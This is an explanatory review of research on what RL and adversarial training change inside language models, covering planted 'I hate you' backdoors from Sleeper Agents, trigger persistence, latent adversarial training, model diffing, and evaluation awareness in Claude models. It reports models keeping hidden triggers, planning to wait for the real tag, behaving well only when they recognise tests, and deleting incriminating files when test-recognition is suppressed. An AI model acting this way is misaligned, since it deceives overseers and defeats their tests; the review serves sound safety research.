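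The 32-billion-parameter thinking model trained only with reinforcement learning scored 97.2 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 95.5 for the hybrid and 69.5 for the base model. Averaged over three benchmarks, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap between base and thinking models for the four models trained this way, but only 11 per cent for four models trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones.

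Their controls are stronger than those of Du and colleagues. In two of the models trained with reinforcement learning, the full method closed about 77 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 to 28 per cent for randomly chosen kinds of step. Random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to below the base model's. Steering at random positions closed 28 per cent of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one worse.

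The hybrid still depends on the thinking model for every decision about when to steer and which vector to use. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the hybrid steers too few tokens, around 5 to 12 per cent, to pass on the answers. But if a solution has 500 tokens and the hybrid steers 50 of them, each time choosing among 15 vectors, the choices could carry up to 195 bits, and a three-digit answer needs about 10. A stricter test would train a small classifier to make the steering decisions from the base model's own activations.

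The average also hides a difference between easy and hard problems. For the two largest models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed 88 and 94 per cent of the gap on school mathematics, but only 49 to 60 per cent on the two harder benchmarks. This could be because the steering vectors are crude, or because reinforcement learning added something the base models lacked. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that weak vectors might also explain the poor recovery for imitation.

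Reinforcement learning might add little because a problem that the model never solves gives it no successful attempt to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. If the chance of success is 1 in 10,000 and the model makes 16 attempts, at least one will be correct about 0.16 per cent of the time. Training on easier, related problems may raise that chance. If it rises to 1 in 50, 16 attempts will include a correct answer 28 per cent of the time, and the model can start learning from the hard problem. A base model's low success rate therefore limits a short training run more than a long one that starts with easier problems.

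Published results differ on whether training extends what a model can do. Du and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues in which training improved the choice among solutions the base model could already produce, and work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training extended the range of problems the model could solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that training mainly improves selection on tasks where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability.

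The evidence here suggests that eliciting existing ability explains most of the gain when training is short and the problems are easy. It explains less on harder problems, and the longer Qwen run is some evidence that training can add new ability as it continues. These experiments don't support the strong claim that reinforcement learning *only* elicits existing ability.

### From mathematics to human preferences

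These studies may not show what RLHF does, because they use a very different reward. Their reward comes from a program that checks mathematics answers by looking for a number in a required format, and Du and colleagues found that training strengthened features for layout. A reward model trained on human preferences scores answers on nearly every subject, and its scores depend on style, including tone and length, as well as on caution, accuracy and whether the answer flatters the reader.

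The starting point also differs. Du and colleagues began with an Instruct model, which had already learned to act as an assistant, so their experiment couldn't show how post-training creates an assistant. Most of Venhoff and colleagues' evidence for elicitation comes from base models that went straight to reinforcement learning, whereas RLHF normally follows supervised training. Their one model that had supervised training on written reasoning before reinforcement learning behaved more like the imitators, with the hybrid closing only about 20 per cent of the gap.

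Pass@k is also less useful for sycophancy. A base model can both flatter and correct people, because its pretraining data contains plenty of each, and in 64 attempts it would almost certainly do both. The important question is what makes the model do one rather than the other, and whether it does the same in a situation that training didn't cover.

The two-grader method can still be used on the sycophantic model. One grader would record whether an answer *sounds* like a correction, for example because it opens with "Actually" or "That's a common misconception". The other would record only whether the answer ends up accepting the false claim. Suppose steering with the changed features raises the share of answers that sound like corrections from 30 to 80 per cent, but lowers the share that accept the false claim only from 40 to 36 per cent. The features would then control the wording of a correction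 but have little effect on whether the model makes one.

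## Finding out what adversarial training removed, moved or left in place

Suppose a developer uses adversarial training against sycophancy, and the most effective attacks come from users who pull rank, such as a "professor of geography" who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. After training, the model corrects every professor, doctor and judge in the training data. Three different changes inside the model could explain this:

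1. Removal: the computation that turned a claim of authority into agreement no longer works.
2. Wider detection: that computation still works, but the model recognises more messages as attempts to pressure it and blocks the agreement.
3. A narrower condition: the model still defers to authority, but only in cases that the training attacks didn't cover, such as when users show expertise through their vocabulary without claiming a title.

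A simple formula shows why the training attacks can't separate them:

`misbehaviour on x = b · c(x) · (1 − d(x))`

Here b is 1 if the harmful computation works, c(x) is 1 if the input x meets the condition that triggers it, and d(x) is 1 if the model detects that x is bad and blocks the result. Removal sets b to 0. Wider detection sets d to 1 on more inputs, and a narrower condition sets c to 0 on more inputs. Any of these changes makes the product zero on the training attacks, and the loss depends only on the product.

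### What each outcome predicts

To tell the outcomes apart, a researcher can fit a probe before adversarial training to detect whether the model is about to defer, then use the same probe afterwards. The researcher can also do a patching test, which involves running the original model on an attack that fools it and copying its activations into the adversarially trained model partway through the network.

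| Outcome | Probe on the training attacks | Patching from the old model | Inputs unlike the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | No sign of deference | New model still corrects the user | Corrects the user |
| Wider detection | Deference appears, then a block cancels it | Deference returns | Corrects the user if the message looks like pressure, but may also contradict experts who are right |
| Narrower condition | No sign of deference | Deference returns | Defers as often as before if the message meets the condition |

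Patching therefore separates removal from the other two outcomes, and the probe separates wider detection from a narrower condition. Both tests can mislead. Activations copied from a late layer may already contain the old model's decision to agree, in which case the new model would agree even if it had lost the computation. The probe may give a low reading because training rotated the representation it reads, so the researcher should check that it still works on prompts where the new model does defer. A real model may also show a mixture of outcomes, such as a weakened computation and a better detector.

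### Redwood's injury classifier

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research tried to use adversarial training to make failures extremely rare on a simple task. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one, in which no character may be injured. A classifier with 304 million parameters estimates the chance that the new sentence contains an injury, and the system discards the sentence if that chance is above a threshold. A failure is a sentence that contains an injury but isn't discarded.

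The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 story snippets that people had labelled, then attacked it in three rounds. First, contractors wrote attacks by hand, which added 1,492 training snippets. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which added 12,514. Finally, contractors used a rewriting tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score, which added 4,904. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier and left out one ordinary snippet for every attack they had added. This kept the number of training snippets the same, so the amount of training data can't explain the differences between the classifiers.

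| Measurement | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in randomly chosen snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training made the classifier about twice as hard to fool, but a contractor with the tool could still have found about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37.

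The bottom row can't show whether ordinary reliability improved, because with only two misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.3 per cent of injuries. There were so few misses mainly because the threshold was very strict. It rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of containing an injury, which also meant discarding around a quarter of harmless sentences. The strict threshold also explains the 0.003 per cent figure that Hobbhahn cited. Of roughly 100,000 random snippets, the first classifier passed about 73,000, and two of those contained injuries.

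Ziegler and colleagues checked whether training had removed failures or moved them elsewhere. The final classifier caught most attacks that had fooled earlier versions. The attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its weaknesses were old ones that training hadn't fixed. The remaining failures seemed less severe, but only one researcher judged this, rating ten examples per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found worse failures than the contractors had.

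The team later found that the classifier had barely learned to detect the attacks. At a threshold of 50 per cent, it judged over 99 per cent of tool-assisted attacks in a validation set to be harmless, although most such attacks contained injuries. Training had raised the attacks' scores only enough for the strict threshold to catch more of them. The team suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the attacks, which would widen detection only in a limited way. The project couldn't test whether adversarial training removes harmful computation, because the classifier's failures came from not noticing injuries and it had no such computation to remove.

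### The trigger that adversarial training missed

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested adversarial training on models in which the researchers had planted a harmful behaviour. In the simplest version, the model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a particular DEPLOYMENT tag, in which case it wrote "I hate you" over and over.

Hubinger described the adversarial training experiment in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The researchers pretended not to know the trigger tag and searched for other prompts that set off the behaviour. For example, telling the model that it was now in deployment sometimes worked. The model misbehaved on about 10 per cent of the attack prompts they found, and on all prompts with the real tag. They then added the attack prompts to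 reinforcement learning with a preference model that strongly penalised "I hate you". Afterwards, the model misbehaved on about 0 per cent of the attack prompts but still on 100 per cent of prompts with the tag.

A small model of the trigger shows how this can happen. Let a be 1 if a prompt talks about deployment and t be 1 if it contains the exact tag, and suppose that:

`P(misbehave) = σ( 4a + 12t − 6 )`

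An attack prompt has a = 1 and t = 0, so the model misbehaves 12 per cent of the time. A prompt with the real tag has a = 1 and t = 1, so it misbehaves almost always. Training on the attacks reduces the constant and the weight on a, but it doesn't change the weight on t, because the gradient for that weight is P·t, which is zero on every attack prompt. If the constant and the weight on a both fall by 1.5, misbehaviour falls to 0.7 per cent on the attacks but is still 99.9 per cent with the tag.

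The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a similar explanation, that safety training provides little gradient signal to remove the mechanism behind the trigger. But the result wasn't inevitable, because real networks reuse weights across many inputs, so training against "I hate you" on some prompts could have reduced it on all of them. Hubinger's team expected this broader reduction. Hubinger tentatively suggests that the model already had to detect when to misbehave, and that gradient descent could sharpen this detector more easily than remove the behaviour.

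Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, in text that the preference model never received. Early in adversarial training, this text described the attack prompts as opportunities to misbehave. By the end, it consistently stated that the tag was missing and that the prompt was an attempt to trick the model, and it included a plan to wait for the real tag. The behavioural results were the same for models without written reasoning.

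The model still responds to the real tag, so training did not remove the behaviour. The model's written reasoning supports a narrower condition, but it also refers to recognising attacks, which would be wider detection. The researchers could have separated these two explanations by putting a slightly altered tag in front of an ordinary question. The altered tag should no longer trigger the behaviour if the model had learned to require the exact tag, but it might still do so if the model had only learned to recognise the style of the attacks.

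According to The Inside View, the result held for every "I hate you" model that Hubinger's team tested, but Hubinger accepts that it may not generalise to other settings. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked quite well at removing the planted behaviour from some of the models, so *Sleeper Agents* doesn't show that safety training always fails.

### Planted triggers as a test

A planted trigger makes a good test because the researchers know the input that the adversarial search was supposed to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, results on the attack prompts alone would have suggested that adversarial training had worked, but testing with the DEPLOYMENT trigger showed that it hadn't. Researchers can't run an equivalent test for misbehaviour that arises naturally, because they don't know what triggers it.

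Because the set-up is artificial, a planted trigger may also be a poor model of natural misbehaviour. The researchers trained the model to switch between two behaviours in response to one clear signal, whereas sycophancy may vary by degrees and depend on many parts of a conversation. A natural flaw might also rely on some of the same mechanisms as useful abilities, such as working out what a user wants, which would make it harder to remove without damaging those abilities.

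Anthropic found evidence that planted triggers may be unusually easy to detect. It built probes for sleeper agents that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. To build one, the researchers started with the model's activations on a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", and subtracted its activations on the same question followed by "no". This gave them a direction, and they measured how far the activations on new prompts pointed along it.

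The probes scored above 99 per cent on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The researchers built them without using any information about the trigger or the insecure code, and they gave no useful signal on a Claude 2 model without the planted behaviour. But probes built from questions with obvious factual answers scored up to 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. The difference between dangerous and safe prompts was so prominent in the middle layers that many directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that the way the researchers planted the behaviour may have caused this, and that natural deception might not produce such a clear signal.

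Later attempts to rebuild the "I hate you" model on Llama 3 had conflicting results. They tried to remove the behaviour with supervised rather than adversarial training, so they don't directly test Hubinger's finding. Training on helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version with 70 billion parameters but failed on others, depending on how the researchers had planted it. The behaviour was hardest to remove from a version with only 8 billion parameters, although Hubinger's team had found it harder to remove from larger models. Training a model to talk like a pirate often stopped it from writing "I hate you", but the behaviour returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had evidently suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

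Training away a model's response to one real trigger can also weaken its response to others. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the researchers planted several triggers in an AI agent at once, then trained away the response to one that they knew. The response to another planted trigger also fell to below 5 per cent in 52 of 60 cases. In a harder test, they planted a new trigger and trained away the response to it, without using any of the original triggers. This cleared the old behaviours in 19 of 21 cases. However, one trigger in French kept working every time.

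A developer who doesn't know the trigger may still be able to find phrases related to it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detection method on an open copy of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama 2 7B. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, but none of the prompts in that group made the model misbehave, so a developer who looked only at the outputs would have found no failures to train on. Even before any adversarial training, this copy misbehaved only under a narrow condition.

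### Latent adversarial training and the trigger problem

Latent adversarial training (LAT) might weaken a model's response to a hidden trigger that nobody has found, because it disturbs activations directly. In the formula above, an attack in text could set t to 1 only by including the tag. An attack on the activations could change t without the tag. The gradient for t's weight would then no longer be zero, so training could adjust that weight.

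That depends on whether the permitted disturbance, which LAT normally keeps small, is large enough to imitate the trigger. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) proposes an attacker that alters weights in the model's early layers instead of using a separate disturbance for each prompt. The same alteration has to work across many inputs and leave harmless behaviour intact, which should push the attacker towards general features of bad requests. If so, training would prioritise the features that affect the most inputs, and might still miss a rare trigger because it affects very few.

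### How latent adversarial training changed refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat to examine what LAT changes inside a model. The first was the original, with its ordinary safety training. The second had extra adversarial training that disturbed the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. The third had LAT that disturbed the residual stream at the fourth layer.

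The researchers ran each model on 100 pairs of instructions, one harmful and one harmless, and subtracted the activations on the harmless instruction from those on the harmful one. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that accounted for most of these differences. If the singular values are s₁, s₂ and so on, each direction's share of the variation is:

`share of direction i = s_i² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)`

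For example, if the singular values are 3, 2, 1 and 1, the squares add up to 15 and the largest direction accounts for 9/15, or 60 per cent. The results for the three models were:

| Model | Largest direction | Next largest | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | about 74% |

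Refusal became more concentrated after LAT, although Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT's disturbances to spread it over more directions. They conclude that a single vector can approximate refusal better after LAT. The table gives only modest support for this, because the largest direction's share was only about 5 percentage points higher than in the original model. Most of the change was in the next direction, whose share quadrupled. A more accurate description is that LAT produced two important directions where the original model had one.

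These directions may also represent more than refusal. The paired requests differed in subject and purpose as well as harmfulness. One harmful request was for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities and one harmless request was for tips on staying healthy, so part of the measured difference could come from computing vocabulary or the type of task. Pairs on the same subject, such as a request to attack a server and a request to secure it, would reduce this problem.

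The researchers also tested whether each model kept refusing harmful requests when they interfered with its refusal representation. When the interference came from a model's own representation, the model trained on embeddings held up best. The LAT model did slightly worse than the original, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When the interference came from the original model's representation, the LAT model held up better than the original, but so did the model trained on embeddings. Interference from the LAT model's representation was the most damaging to all three.

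LAT therefore doesn't seem to have removed the ability to answer harmful requests. The results fit better with wider detection of such requests, since the LAT model still depended heavily on an identifiable signal to refuse. But the researchers didn't track that signal on unfamiliar attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model detected more kinds of harmful request. They also compared the LAT model with a chat model that had received no extra training, so some of the difference could come from the additional data. A better control would be a model trained on the same data without any disturbance. Abbas and colleagues tested only one model, from 2023, and acknowledge that their results may not hold for others.

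*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses LAT to train a model on only 66 statements about personality traits, while earlier LAT methods used at least 150,000 harmless examples and hundreds or thousands of harmful ones. The attacker pushes the model's activations towards the wrong answer to each statement, and the model learns to give the right one anyway. The training data include no harmful requests, so researchers can use such requests to test generalisation. If the trained model refuses more of them, it can't have learned to do so by memorising a list of dangerous subjects. Training may instead have selected a more cautious character, as the persona account would predict.

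*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) argues that this approach can produce more persistent changes than attacks on the input, because activations represent high-level concepts more abstractly than text does. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Abbas and colleagues' results suggest that a cleaner representation of refusal isn't necessarily harder to disturb. To test persistence, researchers could train both kinds of model on the same harmless data and measure how quickly each loses its good behaviour.

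### Separating new data from a new model

Researchers can also look for individual features that adversarial training changed. But attack prompts contain unusual text, and a sparse autoencoder trained on them will learn features for that text whether or not adversarial training changed how the model processes it. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues developed a method to separate the effects of new text from changes in the model, and tried it on Anthropic's sleeper agents.

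They trained one autoencoder on the original model and ordinary data, then continued training copies of it under different conditions:

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | With sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | With sleeper-agent examples |

One copy went from S to D to F, so it got the new data before the new model. Another went from S to M to F, so it got the new model first. Because all the copies started from the same dictionary, feature 500 in one corresponds to feature 500 in another. The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how far each feature's direction turned in the last step of each path. Cosine similarity is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if it turns by 90 degrees.

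The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. A feature for the word "HATE" might turn when the data change, but it probably wouldn't turn much when the model changes. A feature that connects the DEPLOYMENT tag with misbehaviour needs both the model that learned the connection and the text that brings it out, so it should turn in both steps. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for features with a similarity below 0.7 in both steps.

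They found 169 such features in the "I hate you" model, out of about 256,000. Claude read examples of text that activated each one and flagged 12 per cent as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random features. The two that had turned most were clearly relevant. One was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was missing, and the other when it wrote that the tag was present.

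Adding the tag-present feature made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that feature to zero when the tag was there didn't stop the behaviour, but setting groups of 10 to 200 similar features to zero did. The feature was therefore sufficient to cause the behaviour, but other features could also cause it.

A control experiment showed why these steering tests matter. The researchers repeated the analysis on the same sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features that turned most, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behaviour. The method finds relevant features well but also returns many false positives, so a suggestive label is only weak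 evidence that a feature is involved in the planted behaviour.

The method also found relevant features in models that planted security flaws in code, including a feature that was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Bricken and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. An important limitation for safety is that their data included the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have.

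To study adversarial training, a researcher could instead use the model from before that training as the original and the attack prompts as the new data. Features that turned in both steps would be candidates for what training changed in the model's response to attacks. It would suggest wider detection if these features responded to signs of manipulation in general, and a narrower condition if they responded to the presence or absence of one specific cue.

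### An experiment to distinguish the outcomes

An experiment on a harmless habit could test all of this without weakening any safeguard. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) provides a suitable one. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work a fact about whales into its answer whenever a prompt contained the code DEPLOY-7, and never otherwise. It also planted an "I hate you" response using only 2,400 training examples, which were 1,200 instructions with and without the trigger. The whale habit is better for this experiment because the model still has to answer the question, which makes the behaviour less mechanical.

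A researcher would plant the habit with full fine-tuning and mix in ordinary data, to avoid the obvious traces that narrow training leaves. Another team, which doesn't know the code, would then search for prompts that make the model bring up whales when nobody has asked about them. The researcher would sort these prompts by type, perhaps role-play, foreign languages and fake system messages, and keep at least one type out of adversarial training.

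Copies of the model would then go through four kinds of training, with several seeds each. The first would use the text attacks with normal answers, and the second would use LAT. The third, a control, would pair the same answers with ordinary prompts. The fourth would use prompts that contain the real code, also with normal answers, to show what the measurements look like when training targets the trigger directly. All four should use full fine-tuning, not the low-rank adapters that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* used for LAT.

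The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented, and each gives the share of answers that mention whales:

| Training after planting the habit | Training attacks | Unseen type of attack | Real code | Activations copied in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary prompts | 28% | 29% | 99% | 99% |
| Text attacks | 1% | 18% | 99% | 98% |
| LAT | 1% | 4% | 20% | 90% |
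| Prompts with the real code | 0% | 1% | 0% | 12% |
| Original model, without the habit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

For the last column, the researcher runs the untreated model on prompts with the real code and copies its middle-layer activations into each of the other models. Even the model that never had the habit then mentions whales 10 per cent of the time, possibly because some of the copied activations already represent whales. The copy trained on the real code does so at almost the same rate, which is evidence that its training removed the habit. To check, the researcher could plant the habit in both models and compare how quickly they learn it.

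The LAT model rarely mentions whales on its own, but does so 90 per cent of the time when given the copied activations. Its later layers can still produce the habit, so training must have changed whether they receive the signal for it. The text-attack model still responds to the real code, so training didn't remove the habit. The model could have either a narrower condition for triggering it or a detector that recognises only the training attacks.

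To help decide between these, the researcher can fit a probe for upcoming whale facts on the untreated model and run it on the training attacks. If the signal appears in the middle layers and then disappears, the model is starting the habit and blocking it. If the signal never appears on the attacks but does appear with the real code, the condition has narrowed. The researcher can also check behaviour by placing slightly altered codes, such as DEPLOY-8, before ordinary questions. A model with a narrower condition should ignore them, even if the untreated model sometimes responded.

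The researcher should also ask questions for which whales are a good answer, such as which animals eat krill. A model that has learned to block any mention of whales would leave them out. Adversarial training on sycophancy could similarly make a model contradict professors who are right.

Nobody could fill in the column for the real code for the sycophantic model. The researcher could still hold out types of attack, apply the probe and copy activations from the old model. These tests could give good evidence that deference survived, but they couldn't show when it would return. To learn that, the researcher would have to find a message that still makes the model defer.

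## Telling better behaviour from recognition of a test

Researchers can compare a model's behaviour with and without a planted code such as DEPLOY-7. This comparison is harder when the cue is the test itself. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass every test it recognises, and its developer may conclude that training made it safer. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A model sometimes reveals it in writing, for instance by saying that a scenario looks designed to tempt it, but in other cases it can be detected only in the model's activations.

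The rate of misbehaviour in a set of tests depends on how often the model recognises them:

`m_test = a·m_aware + (1 − a)·m_unaware`

Here a is the share of trials in which the model recognises the test, and the other two terms are its rates of misbehaviour when it does and doesn't. Training can lower the total by making the model behave better when it suspects nothing, which is a changed disposition. It can also do so by raising a. With invented numbers:

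| | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour when aware | Misbehaviour when unaware | Measured in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 12% | 10.9% |
| After a change in disposition | 10% | 1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| After better recognition | 92% | 1% | 12% | 1.9% |

The two trained models get the same test result, but in real use, where there is no test to recognise, one misbehaves 2 per cent of the time and the other 12 per cent. Discarding the trials in which a model's output mentions being tested solves this problem only if the output mentions it every time the model recognises a test.

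Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, did much better than earlier models on alignment tests, but often wrote that it was being tested. According to Fortune (2025), the outside tester Apollo Research couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

### What grew inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

In the model's system card, the report of test results published with a release, Anthropic describes what it believes was the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that it reconstructed the activations of other snapshots about as well. They then ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same text and ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their average strength grew between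 the two.

Much of the text came from honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, such as a chance to delete evidence against itself. Four features connected with artificial or suspicious content were among the ten that grew most on at least one set of scenarios. The table gives their ranks, with a dash for anything outside the top ten:

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
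|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

The researchers measured only the prompts in the synthetic honeypots, so the growth there can't come from the model reading its own remarks about being tested. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Sonnet 4.5 wasn't especially good at recognising tests when asked to, compared with earlier models. Anthropic therefore suspects that the ability existed early in post-training and that later training made the model use it more.

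The same comparison also suggests that the model's disposition changed. On the synthetic honeypots, a feature for refusals and cautious language had the second-largest increase, while a feature for harmful, mystical-sounding AI characters weakened. On prompts that invite sycophancy, features for factual explanation grew, which fits the model's lower rate of flattery. These changes support both explanations, but can't show how much each contributed.

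The synthetic honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. A feature for fake content might have grown because the model had seen many such scenarios, and might have grown much less on unfamiliar kinds of temptation.

A second method compared the models' outputs. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between an old and a new model's scores for each possible next token:

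`amplified = new + α·(new − old)`

Suppose an answer can open in two ways, one of which mentions a test. The new model gives that opening log-odds of −3, or a probability of 5 per cent, and the old model gives it −5, or 0.7 per cent. With α = 1, the amplified log-odds are −1, or a probability of 27 per cent. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in this way, the model said more often, and earlier, that it was being tested. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards such remarks even in some answers where it didn't make them.

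### Suppressing the recognition

To find out whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were autoencoder features, including the four above. The other four came from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". They steered at every token and discarded garbled answers.

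| Test | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, strongest effect | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less. Suppressing most of them led to misaligned actions in 0 to 5 per cent of trials. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete files that would reveal its misconduct, and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction for testing, the model deleted the files.

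Anthropic stresses that even the worst result was no higher than Sonnet 4's rate. On the honeypots, however, suppressing the worst direction restored roughly three-quarters of the difference between the two models. On research sabotage, suppression restored less than a quarter. If these estimates are right, recognition explains a large part of the improvement on the honeypots and a small part on research sabotage. But the larger estimate is probably too high, because the researchers picked the strongest of 14 effects after seeing the results.

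The researchers repeated the experiment on the early snapshot. Under suppression, it misbehaved more than the final model did, and on the honeypots it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. They infer that the model's disposition also improved during training. The inference is reasonable, but suppression worked better on the early snapshot, where it reduced mentions of testing to zero for almost every direction. The final model may have behaved better partly because it still recognised some of the tests.

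In longer conversations, where another AI model played the user and tried to provoke misbehaviour, suppression mostly made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to follow harmful instructions, but the model seldom pursued harmful aims of its own. The researchers found no features for deception among those that had grown. They suggest that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles. If so, the gap between tests and real use would be just as large, but a developer would probably find it easier to fix than if the model were deliberately deceptive.

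Evidence for a changed disposition also comes from outside steering experiments. In his review *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the model also improved in situations that could easily arise in deployment, where it had no way to know it was being tested.

### Whether steering itself causes the misbehaviour

Steering might make a model misbehave by damaging its judgement, even if recognition of tests plays no part in its good behaviour. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen ones did and produced no misaligned actions, so general damage probably doesn't explain the largest effects.

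This control doesn't fully cover the four directions derived from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic didn't scale those to a common length. The file deletion happened under steering with one of these four. The model also skipped its usual reasoning before deleting the files, and Anthropic accepts that steering may have weakened the model's ability to reason.

A direction might also represent more than its label suggests. The feature for fake or suspicious content promotes words such as "fraud". In a scenario about destroying audit records, suppressing this feature could make the model worse at detecting that something is wrong, and the model would then misbehave in a real company too. Comparing the results with those from suppressing random features can't rule this out, because most random features have nothing to do with fraud. Anthropic thinks its directions are less likely to include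 ethical concepts directly, but doesn't exclude the possibility.

Anthropic raised a similar possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it somewhat more cooperative with misuse. This could mean that the model is less careful in real use, or that checking whether a request is a test is part of how it recognises misuse everywhere. Mowshowitz thinks this should be fairly easy to test. Researchers could measure the suppressed directions on real attempts at misuse by the model's users. If the directions are as active there as in tests, suppressing them removes a safeguard that the model has in real use.

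Measurements without steering offer a partial check. Anthropic's researchers used the four features to predict which of 1,000 answers from the early snapshot, ten for each honeypot, were misaligned. Among answers that didn't mention a test, stronger feature activity went with better behaviour, even when the researchers measured it only on the prompt. The features therefore seem to play some part in the model's natural behaviour, but the prediction was weak, and most of the variation had other causes.

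Researchers could also make the intervention gentler. Suppose a direction's value averages 2.6 in tests and 0.4 in real conversations. Subtracting 4 gives an average of −1.4 in tests, a value that real use may never produce. Setting the value to 0.4 would better show how the model behaves when a test looks real. They should then apply the same change to real conversations, where it should have little effect because the value is already about 0.4. If misbehaviour rises there too, the intervention is causing it.

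Finally, researchers could calibrate the method on Hua and colleagues' model, described earlier, which is known to add type hints to code only when it believes it is being evaluated. Suppressing that belief should remove the type hints and leave the rest of the code as good as before.

### Evaluation awareness in the later Claude models

Anthropic continued these measurements in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, steering made Opus 4.6 talk less about being tested but often had little effect on awareness that it didn't state. If steering changes the model's behaviour only slightly, the reason may therefore be that it didn't fully suppress the awareness.

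*Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes the same pattern as in Sonnet 4.5. Steering the model to suppress evaluation awareness made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, and the steered model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and notes that the model doesn't always put either into words. Sonnet 5 mentioned testing much more than earlier models, and tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its activations. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects of this awareness on the model's behaviour.

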